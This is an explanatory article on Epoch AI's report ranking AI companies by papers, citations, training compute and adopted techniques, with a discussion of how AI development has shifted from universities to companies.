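# Epoch AI's "Who is leading in AI?" report and the shift of AI development from universities to companies

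## What the report compares, and how it counts papers and citations

On 24 November 2023, Ben Cottier, Tamay Besiroglu and David Owen of Epoch AI, a nonprofit that collects data on AI development, published *Who is leading in AI?* The report ranks leading AI companies by the number of research papers their staff publish, how often other researchers cite those papers, the computing power behind their largest models, and how many of the techniques in large language models came from them. Google, OpenAI and Meta did well on most of these measures, and Chinese companies such as Tencent and Baidu mostly trailed.

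The report ranks only companies, so its rankings can't show whether universities are losing ground. Its abstract opens by calling AI research "increasingly industry-driven", but Cottier and colleagues took that claim from earlier work cited in the introduction and did not measure it themselves. That work includes a 2023 article in *Science* by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, and a study in which Joel Klinger and colleagues found that papers with company authors receive about twice as many citations as papers without. Stanford's AI Index for 2023 had ranked companies and universities together, and Chinese universities had produced the most papers over the decade.

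Epoch AI began in 2021 as a group of volunteers gathering figures on hundreds of machine learning models. According to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, the volunteers founded the organisation after the success of their 2022 paper on training compute. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that chips perform while training a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. Epoch estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2e25 FLOP (2 followed by 25 zeros), the most of any known training run when the report came out.

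Epoch keeps such estimates in a hand-curated database, which the 2023 report calls the PCD database (for parameters, compute and data). Epoch labels some models in the database "notable". An older set of rules, in Epoch AI's *Epoch Database Guide*, required a model to meet at least one of four criteria: an improvement on the best result in a recognised test, more than 1,000 citations, historical relevance, or significant use. The current rules, on Epoch AI's *Inclusion* page, raise the citation threshold to 5,000 and also admit models that were expensive enough to train, so the label no longer covers quite the same models. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the database defines a "frontier" model as one that ranked among the ten with the most training compute when it came out.

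### From 25 companies to 66,175 papers

The papers come from OpenAlex, a free catalogue of scholarly works, their authors, affiliations and citations. To decide which companies to look at, Cottier and colleagues made two counts. They took the 100,000 most cited works that OpenAlex labels as artificial intelligence or machine learning, and added up each company's citations. Then they counted each company's notable models in the Epoch database. The two counts have different units, so they converted each into a standard score, the number of standard deviations by which a company lies above or below the mean:

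$$z = \frac{x - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

Epoch AI added each company's two scores and kept the 25 companies with the highest totals. A company two standard deviations above the mean in citations and average in models would tie with one that was one standard deviation above the mean in both.

Cottier and colleagues used both counts because either one alone would leave out a company that plainly belongs. OpenAI was too small to qualify on citations, and SenseTime, a Chinese computer-vision company, publicised too few of its models to qualify on models. The researchers call the cutoff of 25 companies somewhat arbitrary, since the scores drop into a long tail after the first five. They removed two companies that had qualified only because of a single outlier, which left 23.

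Epoch AI merged the branches of each company, partly because OpenAlex often assigns papers to the wrong branch. It kept DeepMind separate from Google because DeepMind had long operated with considerable independence, so "Google" in the rankings excludes DeepMind. Epoch AI then collected every AI or machine learning work from January 2010 to 1 June 2023 with at least one author at a chosen company. Repeated titles, often the same paper on two websites, made up 14% of this list, and removing them left 66,175 papers.

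An old paper has had longer to gather citations than a new one, so the report counts only citations from the year of publication and the three years after it. This works less well at the ends of the period than in the middle, because a paper from 2022 had barely a year and a half to gather citations before the data ended, and OpenAlex had no citation counts from before 2012.

Every company with an author on a paper gets full credit. If a paper with 32 citations has one author at Microsoft and another at Nvidia, each company receives 32. Only 3.6% of the papers involve more than one of the chosen companies, so this double counting has little effect. Full credit has a larger effect on the last measure, citations per author, because it makes companies that often write papers with universities look more productive than they are. That measure divides the citations to a company's papers from each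 year by the number of distinct authors at the company that year, then averages the results over the years. If one Microsoft researcher writes a paper with nine university researchers, Microsoft gets all the citations but adds only one author to its count. Such papers are common. In a separate dataset that Färber and Tampakis assembled for *Analyzing the Impact of Companies on AI Research Based on Publications* (2023), about 3,800 papers had both company and university authors, compared with 1,500 from companies alone.

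### Who leads, and on which count

Google and Microsoft have the most papers and the most citations. Citations per paper give a very different order:

| Company | Papers | Mean citations per paper | Papers × mean (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 163 | 125 | 20,000 |
| DeepMind | 755 | 91 | 69,000 |
| Meta | 3,329 | 56 | 186,000 |
| Google | 10,094 | 43 | 434,000 |
| Microsoft | 14,550 | 23 | 335,000 |
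| Baidu | 1,920 | 19 | 36,000 |

A few papers collect most of the citations, so the mean can be far higher than what a typical paper receives. Among company papers at five large AI conferences, Färber and Tampakis found a mean of 80 citations and a median of 5. OpenAI's mean of 125 is therefore a poor guide to its typical paper. To allow for this, Cottier and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which ranks all the papers of two companies together and checks whether one company's papers tend to rank higher. A single very highly cited paper then counts as just one high-ranking paper. On this test, OpenAI still differs from DeepMind, Meta from Google, and Microsoft from Baidu, but DeepMind and SenseTime do not clearly differ (p = 0.08).

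The length of the citation window doesn't change the results much either. Shortening the window from two full years of follow-up to one, so that it covers only the publication year and the next, leaves the top five companies by total citations the same. With no limit, the top six stay the same, but Google's lead over Microsoft is no longer statistically significant, and Meta draws level with OpenAI in citations per author.

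Färber and Tampakis provide a partial cross-check. They used journal and conference papers from 2012 onwards and counted DeepMind as part of Google. They also found Google first among companies by citations (over 74,000), with Microsoft second, Facebook third and Tencent tenth. But they took their data from Microsoft Academic Graph, a discontinued catalogue that OpenAlex drew on heavily, so the agreement confirms the method more than the underlying data.

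The Chinese companies trail Google and Microsoft most in citations per author. Huawei and Tencent rank fourth and sixth by number of papers, but they and Baidu are far behind on this measure. SenseTime is the exception, with 37 citations per author against 26 for Microsoft and 47 for DeepMind. Tencent is a partial exception, since it rose from under 10 in 2010–2016 to over 30 in 2017–2023, about level with Microsoft. Cottier and colleagues suggest that the overall gap may reflect a difference in talent, but Tencent's rise makes that explanation less certain for the later years than their summary implies.

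Later counts show a similar pattern for whole countries. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University counted about 460,000 AI articles from China and 262,000 from the United States from 2019 to 2024, but the Chinese articles averaged 22.3 citations each and the American ones 33.9. Among companies, Poleg's *Companies Publishing the Most AI Research* shows Alphabet and Microsoft still leading by number of papers through 2025, with several Chinese companies catching up quickly.

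### The OpenAI correction

OpenAlex's records for OpenAI were unusually poor. A search for the company's name in papers' affiliation text found 236 works, while a search by OpenAlex's own label for the institution found 81. Cottier and colleagues copied the titles from OpenAI's research page, matched them to entries in OpenAlex, and added the missing labels by hand. This added 82 papers, for a total of 163.

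OpenAI's citations rose from about 13,000 to 20,000, and it moved up one place in total citations. Its citations per author fell from 163 to 96 because its average number of distinct authors per year rose faster, from 16 to 31.

Part of that fall is simple division. Citations grew by a factor of about 1.5 and authors by about 1.9, which should bring 163 down to roughly 130. The rest seems to come from the order of averaging. Write $C_t$ for the citations to a company's papers from year $t$ and $A_t$ for that year's authors. Over $T$ years, the published measure is

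$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{C_t}{A_t}$$

Dividing average citations by average authors would instead give

$$\frac{\sum_t C_t}{\sum_t A_t} = \sum_t \left(\frac{A_t}{\sum_s A_s}\right)\frac{C_t}{A_t}$$

This second expression is also an average of the yearly ratios, but it gives more weight to years with more authors. The published measure weights every year equally.

Suppose a company has 2 authors and 400 citations in its first year, then 50 authors and 2,500 citations in its second. The yearly ratios are 200 and 50, so the published measure, their average, is 125. Dividing total citations by total authors gives 2,900/52, or about 56. If someone then finds ten missing authors for the first year but no new citations, the published measure drops from 125 to about 42, while the other drops only from 56 to 47. A small company's score can therefore depend heavily on one year with few authors, when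 a few missing records change the ratio most.

The same calculation puts Tencent at a disadvantage. OpenAlex lists far fewer company authors before 2017 than after (for Baidu, under 50 a year before and over 200 after), but the average over the whole period gives every year equal weight.

DeepMind's records were also incomplete, with 801 works listed under its label but 1,182 found by name. Cottier and colleagues did not correct them, because the relative gap was smaller and DeepMind had enough papers that errors would affect its result less. This was a reasonable use of limited time, but it means OpenAI's score of 96 and DeepMind's 47 come from differently cleaned data, and cleaning changed OpenAI's score by about 40%. OpenAI would probably still lead DeepMind, since finding more DeepMind authors is more likely to lower DeepMind's score than to double it. DeepMind's lead over SenseTime is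 less certain.

### Errors in the catalogue

The most striking wrong label concerned AlexNet, the image-recognition network whose success in 2012 started the deep learning boom. Its authors were at the University of Toronto, but OpenAlex credited a 2017 journal reprint of the paper to OpenAI, where one of them, Ilya Sutskever, then worked. (It also swapped two authors' affiliations, placing Sutskever at Google and Geoffrey Hinton at OpenAI.) The reprint had 18,199 citations, nearly as many as the corrected total for all of OpenAI's papers, although that total covers only the four-year window. Cottier and colleagues removed the reprint. They also corrected the name of SenseTime, which OpenAlex listed as "Group Sense".

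For the remaining labels, they checked how often the affiliation text failed to mention the company. The average was 9%, and the highest rate was Uber's, at 22%. They regard these figures as loose upper bounds on the error rate, because most of the failures were papers with no affiliation text, and the three such papers they inspected had the right label. The check can catch papers that OpenAlex wrongly assigned to a company, but not papers that it failed to assign to one, because those never enter the sample.

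Missing affiliations are a known weakness of OpenAlex. Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, report an estimate that over 60% of its records lack some or all institutional information. *Comparison of OpenAlex and Scopus coverage of German institutions' publications* (2026) finds that OpenAlex has good coverage but less precise affiliations than Scopus, a commercial rival, and that this most affects absolute counts of papers. Neither result is specific to AI companies, but both are reasons to trust large gaps in the Epoch rankings, such as Google's lead over Baidu, and to ignore small ones.

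OpenAlex's coverage also declines from 2021, noticeably in 2022, because Microsoft Academic Graph stopped adding new entries in May 2021. Cottier and colleagues kept the affected years and addressed the problem by splitting the data into 2010–2016 and 2017–2023. Google and Microsoft lead in citations in both periods, and the large American companies stay ahead of the Chinese ones in the first. The split works well for the older companies but less well for OpenAI, which was founded in 2015 and has nearly all of its record in the second period, where the affected years fall.

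Epoch AI also compared OpenAlex with Semantic Scholar, another catalogue, for the 42,255 papers it could match. Semantic Scholar's citation counts were on average 1.9 times OpenAlex's, and the ratio varied by company: 4.2 for OpenAI, 3.6 for DeepMind, 1.4 for Xerox. Epoch AI could not tell which catalogue was more accurate, but said the choice wouldn't alter the conclusions. The ratios support this. Adjusting for the difference would put OpenAI and DeepMind further ahead in citations per paper. The gap between the American giants and the Chinese companies would stay about the same, since Google, Microsoft, Meta, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and SenseTime all have ratios between 1.9 and 2.1.

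"Who is leading in AI?" includes no such test for Chinese research outside the venues that OpenAlex covers. It notes only that a large portion of Chinese AI work appears elsewhere, and that Tencent had received more patents since 2010 than Microsoft or Google. This weakens the talent explanation more than any error in the catalogue does, because a company whose engineers mostly file patents will score badly on citations however able they are.

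American companies now leave much of their work out of journals too. *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI startups have never published a research paper") (许, 2026) covers a July 2026 preprint by John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford, who searched for papers led by staff at 317 AI startups worth over a billion dollars. They found none for more than half of the startups. OpenAI accounted for nearly 40% of the citations in the set, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had led five or more papers. Avijit Ghosh of the model-hosting company Hugging Face pointed out that many AI companies now release findings as blog posts and technical reports, which the Stanford team did not count.

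## How the report ranks companies by training compute and adopted techniques

Besides counting papers, Cottier and colleagues compared companies by training compute and adopted techniques. These two measures rely less on how much a company publishes, since a company can publish few papers and still build some of the largest models. Anthropic, which started in 2021, was too new for the paper counts in the 2023 report, but it had one of the three largest known training runs.

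### Estimating the compute behind a model

When a company does not state its training compute, Epoch estimates it in one of three ways, which Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes. The preferred way is to count the operations from the size of the model and the amount of training data. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called parameters, and it processes text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. For each token, the chips perform about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. They then work backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about twice as many operations again. With $N$ parameters and $D$ training tokens, training compute is therefore roughly

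$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Some models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of the network for each token. For these, $N$ includes only the parameters in use.

Meta's LLaMA 65B makes a good example because Meta published both numbers. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, give 65.2 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, so

$$6 \times (6.52 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.4 \times 10^{12}) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP}$$

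In the second method, Epoch multiplies the number of chips by the training time and each chip's top speed, then reduces the result because chips in large training runs typically reach only 30–50% of that speed. Touvron and colleagues report training for about 21 days on 2,048 Nvidia A100 chips. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second in the number format common in training, so the cluster could have performed at most about 1.2e24 operations in that time. Taking 30–50% of this gives 3.5e23 to 5.8e23 FLOP, a range that includes the first estimate.

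The third way uses test scores to estimate compute for models whose developers disclose very little. Epoch plots the scores of models with known compute against that compute and fits a curve for each of many tests. It then uses the curves to estimate how much compute it would take to reach the scores of a model whose compute is unknown. This assumes that the model's developer got about as much performance from each operation as the other developers did. If its training methods were better, the estimate will be too high.

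OpenAI published neither the size of GPT-4 nor the amount of training data. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 2e25 FLOP, based on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time. By that estimate, GPT-4 took about 37 times as much compute as LLaMA 65B. But Epoch AI grades the estimate "Speculative", its lowest grade, which means a 90% chance that the true value lies within a factor of 31 in either direction, from about 6.5e23 FLOP, barely above LLaMA, to 6e26. Estimates based on a developer's published numbers, such as the one for LLaMA, get the grade "Confident", which narrows the range to a factor of three.

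### The compute ranking in 2023

OpenAI ranked first by training compute in 2023 with GPT-4. Google came second with PaLM 2, at 7e24 FLOP, and Anthropic third with Claude 2, at 4e24. GPT-4 used 2.9 times as much compute as PaLM 2, which used 1.8 times as much as Claude 2. Even "Confident" estimates can be wrong by that much, so the order of the three is uncertain. Their lead over Meta is more certain. Cottier and colleagues found that Meta had always trailed the largest training run at the time, and came closest in May 2022, when the gap was sixfold.

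They also measured how fast each company's largest run had grown. The periods differ in length, so the totals are easier to compare as yearly rates. Growth by a factor of $G$ over $T$ years is $G^{1/T}$ per year:

| | Total growth | Period | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's largest run | 10 million-fold | 11 years | 4.3× |
| OpenAI's and Meta's largest runs | 1 million-fold | 6 years | 10× |
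| Average notable model | 4,000-fold | 6 years | 4.0× |

The compute used in Google's largest training runs grew only slightly faster than that of the average notable model. Google led for much of the 2010s because it started early, with large runs. OpenAI and Meta started with much smaller runs, so much of their tenfold yearly growth was catching up. Once a company has caught up, its compute can grow only as fast as the frontier does. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute grew by a factor of about 4.2 a year.

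### Counting techniques

To find out whose ideas went into these models, Cottier and colleagues took a list of techniques from a 2023 survey of large language models by Wayne Xin Zhao and colleagues. For each technique, they looked for the earliest paper to introduce it and noted where its authors worked. They then went through the papers on the ten largest documented language models and recorded which techniques each model used. The results are in a public spreadsheet, Epoch AI's *Origin and occurrence of LLM innovations* (2023).

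Twenty-six techniques had at least one company author and appeared in at least one of the ten models. They include the Transformer, which is the network design behind almost all large language models, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A technique that appears in six models counts as six adoptions.

| Company | Techniques | Adoptions | Adoptions per technique |
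|---|---|---|---|
| Google (without DeepMind) | 14 | 55 | 3.9 |
| OpenAI | 5 | 19 | 3.8 |
| Meta | 3 | 13 | 4.3 |

Adoptions per technique are so similar that counting each company's techniques would have given the same ranking. The ranking therefore depends mostly on which techniques are included and who is credited with them.

Google's lead is large enough to survive most changes to the list of techniques. Three of its 14 techniques come from the paper that introduced the Transformer, but counting them as one would still leave Google with 12. OpenAI's second place is less secure because it depends on "prompting for in-context learning", which means putting a few worked examples into a model's prompt. Cottier and colleagues expected some readers to dispute that this is a technique. Without it, OpenAI and Meta swap places, so it must account for at least seven of OpenAI's 19 adoptions.

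Meta's position depends on a similar judgement. One of its three techniques is pre-normalisation, which keeps training stable by rescaling the inputs to each part of the network instead of the outputs. Cottier and colleagues credit it to Alexei Baevski and Michael Auli of Meta, whose paper was the earliest they found to use it in a Transformer. But the Meta researchers who built LLaMA say OpenAI's GPT-3 inspired them to use it, and a paper on Nvidia's Megatron-LM cites OpenAI's GPT-2 and Google's BERT.

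The choice of models also affects the results. Cottier and colleagues left out GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 because too little was public about their techniques. None of the ten models they used came from OpenAI, while three came from DeepMind and two from Meta. OpenAI's techniques could therefore be counted only when other companies' models adopted them. This probably lowered its count, because developers tend to use and cite their own work. For example, of the 17 techniques in DeepSeek-V3 that Barnett (2025) listed in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, five came from DeepSeek, the Chinese company that built the model. Cottier and colleagues call their choices "somewhat arbitrary" and ask readers to treat these results with particular caution.

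### What the count leaves out about universities

The results exclude every technique whose authors all worked at universities. One of these is Adam, a widely used optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. Kingma and Ba introduced it in *Adam* (2014) while at the universities of Amsterdam and Toronto. The current online copy of their paper also lists OpenAI as Kingma's employer, although the paper is older than OpenAI. An automatic search of current copies could have credited Adam to OpenAI, an error similar to the one OpenAlex made with AlexNet. Cottier and colleagues avoided this by using affiliations from the time of publication.

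The report credits a company with a technique if even one author lists the company as an affiliation. *Layer Normalization* (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016) introduced LayerNorm, which shortens training by rescaling the signals within each layer of a network. Ba and Kiros listed only the University of Toronto, while Hinton listed "University of Toronto and Google Inc." Google therefore gets full credit for LayerNorm, which Cottier and colleagues name alongside the Transformer as one of Google's most adopted techniques. Toronto gets no credit, and if Hinton had not listed Google, the report would have left LayerNorm out of its results.

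This rule leaves out RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that needs less computation. Zhang and Sennrich developed it at the universities of Edinburgh and Zurich and described it in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). Meta used RMSNorm in LLaMA, along with AdamW, a version of Adam, and byte-pair encoding, which splits text into tokens. Barnett classes all three techniques as academic. LLaMA is one of the ten models in the 2023 count, but none of the three is among the 26 techniques. The published ranking would therefore be the same even if universities had supplied half of the techniques used in these models.

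Barnett's own list gives a rough idea of the missing share. Of the 36 techniques it covers, which Meta and DeepSeek used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, it assigns seven to academia, about a fifth, and 29 to industry. Each technique gets only one label, which hides collaborations, and both models come from companies that may prefer their own methods. Still, universities' share of these techniques is far below their share of papers. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) attributes 4,851 papers on foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) to academic institutions and 1,425 to companies, although Google and Microsoft had more papers than any single university.

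Barnett also estimated the compute used in each technique's original experiments. Six of the seven academic techniques took less than 1e21 FLOP, under 1/500 of the compute used to train LLaMA 65B. The seventh, which finishes training on especially high-quality data, took 1.25e23 FLOP, nearly a quarter of LLaMA's total. About half of the 36 techniques would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019.

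However, the compute needed per technique grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding techniques that needed almost none, while the computing performance that a dollar buys grew only about 1.3-fold. The compute figures omit failed and unpublished experiments, so the real totals were higher. Some techniques also take few operations but need many chips at once. Nvidia's tests of one method for splitting a model across chips took a negligible number of operations, but used hardware equal to several hundred of the company's later H100 chips.

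Counting techniques also gives a minor adjustment the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to measure how much compute each technique saves. They trained small language models with and without particular techniques, compared how much compute each version needed to reach the same accuracy, and extrapolated the results to the scale of 2023 models. Together, the techniques made training about 3,360 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the older kind of network that the Transformer replaced.

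The switch to the Transformer accounted for a factor of 352. Another factor of 3.7 came from DeepMind's "Chinchilla" rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. These gains multiply, so the natural way to compare them is by their logarithms:

$$\frac{\ln(352 \times 3.7)}{\ln(3{,}360)} \approx 0.88$$

Two changes thus account for 88% of the improvement, and both came from Google or DeepMind. Weighting techniques by their effect would make the companies' share larger than Barnett's list suggests, and would raise DeepMind, which ranked behind Meta in the 2023 count. But Gundlach and colleagues tested models with at most 29 million parameters, over 2,000 times smaller than LLaMA 65B, so the exact percentage depends heavily on the extrapolation. They also measured improvement starting from the LSTM, which university researchers developed in the 1990s, so the percentage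 leaves out that contribution.

### The ranking in late 2026

Epoch now also tracks how much computing power each company uses in total. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) expresses this as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips, whether the company owns them or rents them. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates:

| Developer | H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval |
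|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These totals aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ranking, because they include compute used for research and running products as well as training. OpenAI, for instance, used about half of its 2025 compute to serve users. The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been first.

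Anthropic has since been gaining. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, its spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, against threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of close to $40 billion, not far below the roughly $50 billion OpenAI has committed to spend on compute in 2026.

Counts of notable models also show Anthropic rising and Meta falling back. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), takes its counts from the Epoch database. OpenAI had 19 notable models in 2025, Google (here including DeepMind) 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7. Those 7 are more than half of Anthropic's total of 13. Meta had only 3 in 2025, although its total of 86 since 2014 is second only to Google's 191.

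A count like this favours companies that release many models, and it changes as Epoch adds entries. The PDF of the AI Index lists 50 American and 30 Chinese notable models for 2025, while Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the web version of the same chapter, lists 59 and 35. Revisions of this size don't easily explain Meta's drop from second place to three models. Meta had fewer notable releases, but it still had the computing power of about a million H100s.

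The leading Chinese companies have changed. In 2023, the ten largest documented language models included one each from Baidu, Huawei and Inspur. In 2025, Alibaba had more notable models than any other Chinese company. DeepSeek was second with four, and Baidu had one. Epoch's chip estimates do not yet cover Chinese developers, so they don't measure how far behind these companies are in compute.

Other comparisons still put the Chinese companies behind. Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. On Epoch's index of cybersecurity skills, the best downloadable model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores about as well as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. That is a short delay, but the index measures only one kind of ability.

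### Less disclosure since 2023

In 2023, Cottier and colleagues expected any undisclosed training runs to make little difference to their ranking. That is harder to assume now, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the training time for several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI. Developers kept the training code private for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 and made it open source for only four. In 2020, about as many models had open-source training code as private code.

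Without these details, Epoch AI can't count a model's operations directly, and estimates from hardware depend on guesses about how long the chips ran. Researchers are often left to infer compute from test scores. A ranking based on those estimates is largely a ranking by scores, so it doesn't provide separate evidence about who is ahead. If a company finds a more efficient way to train, this method will overestimate the compute it used. Epoch AI warns users to exclude such estimates from any study of how compute affects performance. Stanford HAI cautions that recent comparisons between American and Chinese training runs lack full support because American developers do not report their compute.

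Companies still disclose some figures about their total computing power. OpenAI has reported that the electrical capacity of its data centres rose from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. From this, Epoch calculates that OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years. But readers cannot tell from the electrical capacity how much of that computing power went into any one model.

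Secrecy affects the count of techniques even more, because nobody can infer from test scores which optimiser or normalisation method a developer used. Barnett studied Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 because their developers had described the training in detail, and acknowledges that this misses techniques used in closed models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Repeating the 2023 count today would favour companies that still publish their methods and miss any university technique that a company uses only in its closed models.

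## How the shift from universities to companies is measured

"Who is leading in AI?" compares only companies, so the evidence of a shift away from universities comes from other researchers. They have mostly counted important AI models and research papers. Companies now make nearly all of the important models, but universities still write most of the papers.

### Sector labels and notable models

Epoch AI labels a model in its database "Industry" if its authors work for private organisations and "Academia" if they work at universities. A model counts as a collaboration if at least 30% of its authors come from each group, so one with eight company authors and two university authors presumably counts as industry. The database fills in the label automatically from the list of organisations behind the model. That list does not include the number of authors from each organisation, so models near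 the 30% threshold may be mislabelled.

Counts by sector usually include only notable models, which make up 1,128 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database. A model can qualify as notable through citations, record results or historical significance. Epoch now also includes models that have more than a million monthly users, and models that cost more to train than a million dollars (in 2023 prices) or 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Its staff can add others they judge equally notable.

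From a copy of the database made in February 2026, Stanford HAI counted 95 notable models for 2025:

| Sector | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | 87 | 91.6% |
| Industry–academia collaboration | 5 | 5.3% |
| Other | 2 | 2.1% |
| Academia | 1 | 1.1% |

Counting every collaboration as academic would raise the academic share to only 6/95, or 6.3%, so how collaborations are labeled makes little difference to the overall result.

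Some models labelled as industry may still include university work. Stanford HAI's list of the organisations behind the 2025 models credits Tsinghua University with four models, the University of Illinois with three, and two Hong Kong institutions with one each. Only six models have an academic or collaborative label, compared with these nine university credits. Several universities may have worked on the same model, or university authors may have made up less than 30% of some teams.

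Other charts of the shift often use the same data. For example, Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* takes its models and sector labels from Epoch, so its agreement with the AI Index is not independent evidence.

### The models that use the most compute

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson et al., 2024), which shares an author (Tamay Besiroglu) with Epoch's 2023 report, studies the shift among the largest models. It compares the training compute of each of about 650 notable models with that of other models from the same period and focuses on the top quarter. A fixed threshold in FLOP would have excluded nearly all the early models because training compute has grown so fast.

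University labs made about 65% of these large models in the early 2010s, but only about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams with only company researchers have dominated since 2017, and made about 81% of the large models in 2022. The large models number only about 160, a quarter of the 650, and are spread over decades, so the figure for any single year is imprecise, but the fall from 65% to 10% is too large to be explained by a few models.

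Collaborations between universities and companies have made up about 20% of the large models since 2012, compared with less than 10% in the early 2000s. Besiroglu and colleagues suggest that these projects helped academics move into company jobs, and so helped companies become the main developers of large models.

The gap is widest for models that learn from huge amounts of unlabelled text or images. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies alone made 16 and universities alone made one. The largest such model from a university-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which learned from protein sequences. The team used supercomputers from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but the model still took less than 1% of the compute of the largest company model.

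The divide may be narrower in China. Chinese research organisations made a notable fraction of the large models developed outside industry, and government-sponsored labs such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence provide money and compute.

Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson had already found, in a 2023 *Science* article, that companies' share of the largest models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. They looked at the ten models with the most parameters, averaged over three years. This is a much smaller group than the top quarter by compute, which may be why their figure is higher than 81%. The two studies are not independent, because both used the dataset that grew into the Epoch database, and Thompson worked on both.

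Ahmed and colleagues also had evidence from outside that dataset. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* summarises it, with an updated figure for benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare models:

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New AI PhDs who took jobs in industry | 21% (2004) | nearly 70% (2020) |
| Papers at ten leading conferences with a company co-author | 22% (2000) | 38% (2020) |
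| Benchmarks on which a company, alone or with a university, had the best model | 26% (2013) | 90% (2022) |

Companies' hiring of AI faculty from American computer science departments also grew eightfold from 2006. The job figures are especially useful because they don't depend on anyone's judgement of which models are important. The benchmark figures probably overstate what companies did alone, since they count every joint result as a company result. The change at conferences was much smaller, and 62% of the papers in 2020 had no company author.

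### Hardware and the reasons for the gap

Besiroglu and colleagues also compared the hardware that researchers reported in papers at NeurIPS 2021, one of the largest machine learning conferences. On average, teams with company authors used hardware with five times the top speed of other teams' hardware. About 30% of company teams had better hardware than the best-equipped university team, so the gap comes largely from a minority of company teams with very powerful machines.

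The sample size is unclear. The caption to the comparison gives 2,333 papers, while the methods section describes a random sample of 519. The larger number is probably the conference's total, since the researchers elsewhere describe 65 papers as about 3% of the conference. Top hardware speed is also only a rough measure of compute, because it leaves out how long the hardware ran.

The researchers propose four reasons for the gap:

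- Universities have less money for chips.
- Large clusters need dedicated engineers, whereas PhD students mostly work alone or in small teams.
- Many leading company labs belong to cloud providers such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, or have partnerships with them, and get computing power free or at a discount.
- Academics work on a wider range of questions, many of which need little compute.

A lack of money, engineers or chips would stop universities from training large models even if they wanted to. But the figures could look similar if universities had enough of all three and had different interests from companies.

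There is good evidence that the shortage is real. Brookings reports that academic demand for graphics chips on Canada's national computing platform had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that the platform could meet only 20% of that demand in recent years. Public budgets were also small compared with company spending. American federal agencies put about $1.5 billion into AI in 2021, roughly what Google had spent on DeepMind alone in 2019.

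The evidence from research topics is harder to interpret. Besiroglu and colleagues searched the abstracts of about 1.2 million papers in 25 areas of machine learning for words that suggest heavy computing, such as "GPU" and "large-scale". From 2012 to 2021, a 10% rise in an area's use of these words was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of its papers written by university-only teams. In language modelling, the fall was 2.76%. The words became 33.0% more common in company abstracts and 17.8% more common in academic ones.

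This is consistent with a shortage of compute, but also with companies moving into these areas while academics carried on as before. The word list is also loose, with entries such as "size", "memory" and "days", although the researchers found that reasonable changes to it did not alter the general result.

### How the rules for notable models affect the result

Epoch's current rules for deciding which models are notable favour companies. Few universities run products with a million monthly users, and few can spend a million dollars on one training run. Besiroglu and colleagues note that even the medium and large versions of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, can be too expensive for academic projects to train. A company's model can count as notable because it was expensive, even if it broke no records and few researchers cited it.

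The cost rule also affects the trend. Early models were much cheaper to train, so the rule mostly adds recent ones, and companies do most of the expensive training. Industry's share of notable models would therefore rise somewhat even if universities kept producing as many influential models as before.

Epoch AI raised the citation threshold from 1,000 to 5,000, which makes it harder for academic models to qualify because a university lab is more likely to become known for a paper than for a product. It is unclear when the threshold changed. Epoch AI still lists the old number on *AI Models*, the main page for the database, and does not mention the change in its log of revisions.

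For older models, though, a higher citation threshold may make the shift look smaller. Universities led in notable models until 2014, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*. If Epoch removes academic models from those years because they have only 2,000 citations, the universities' early lead will look smaller.

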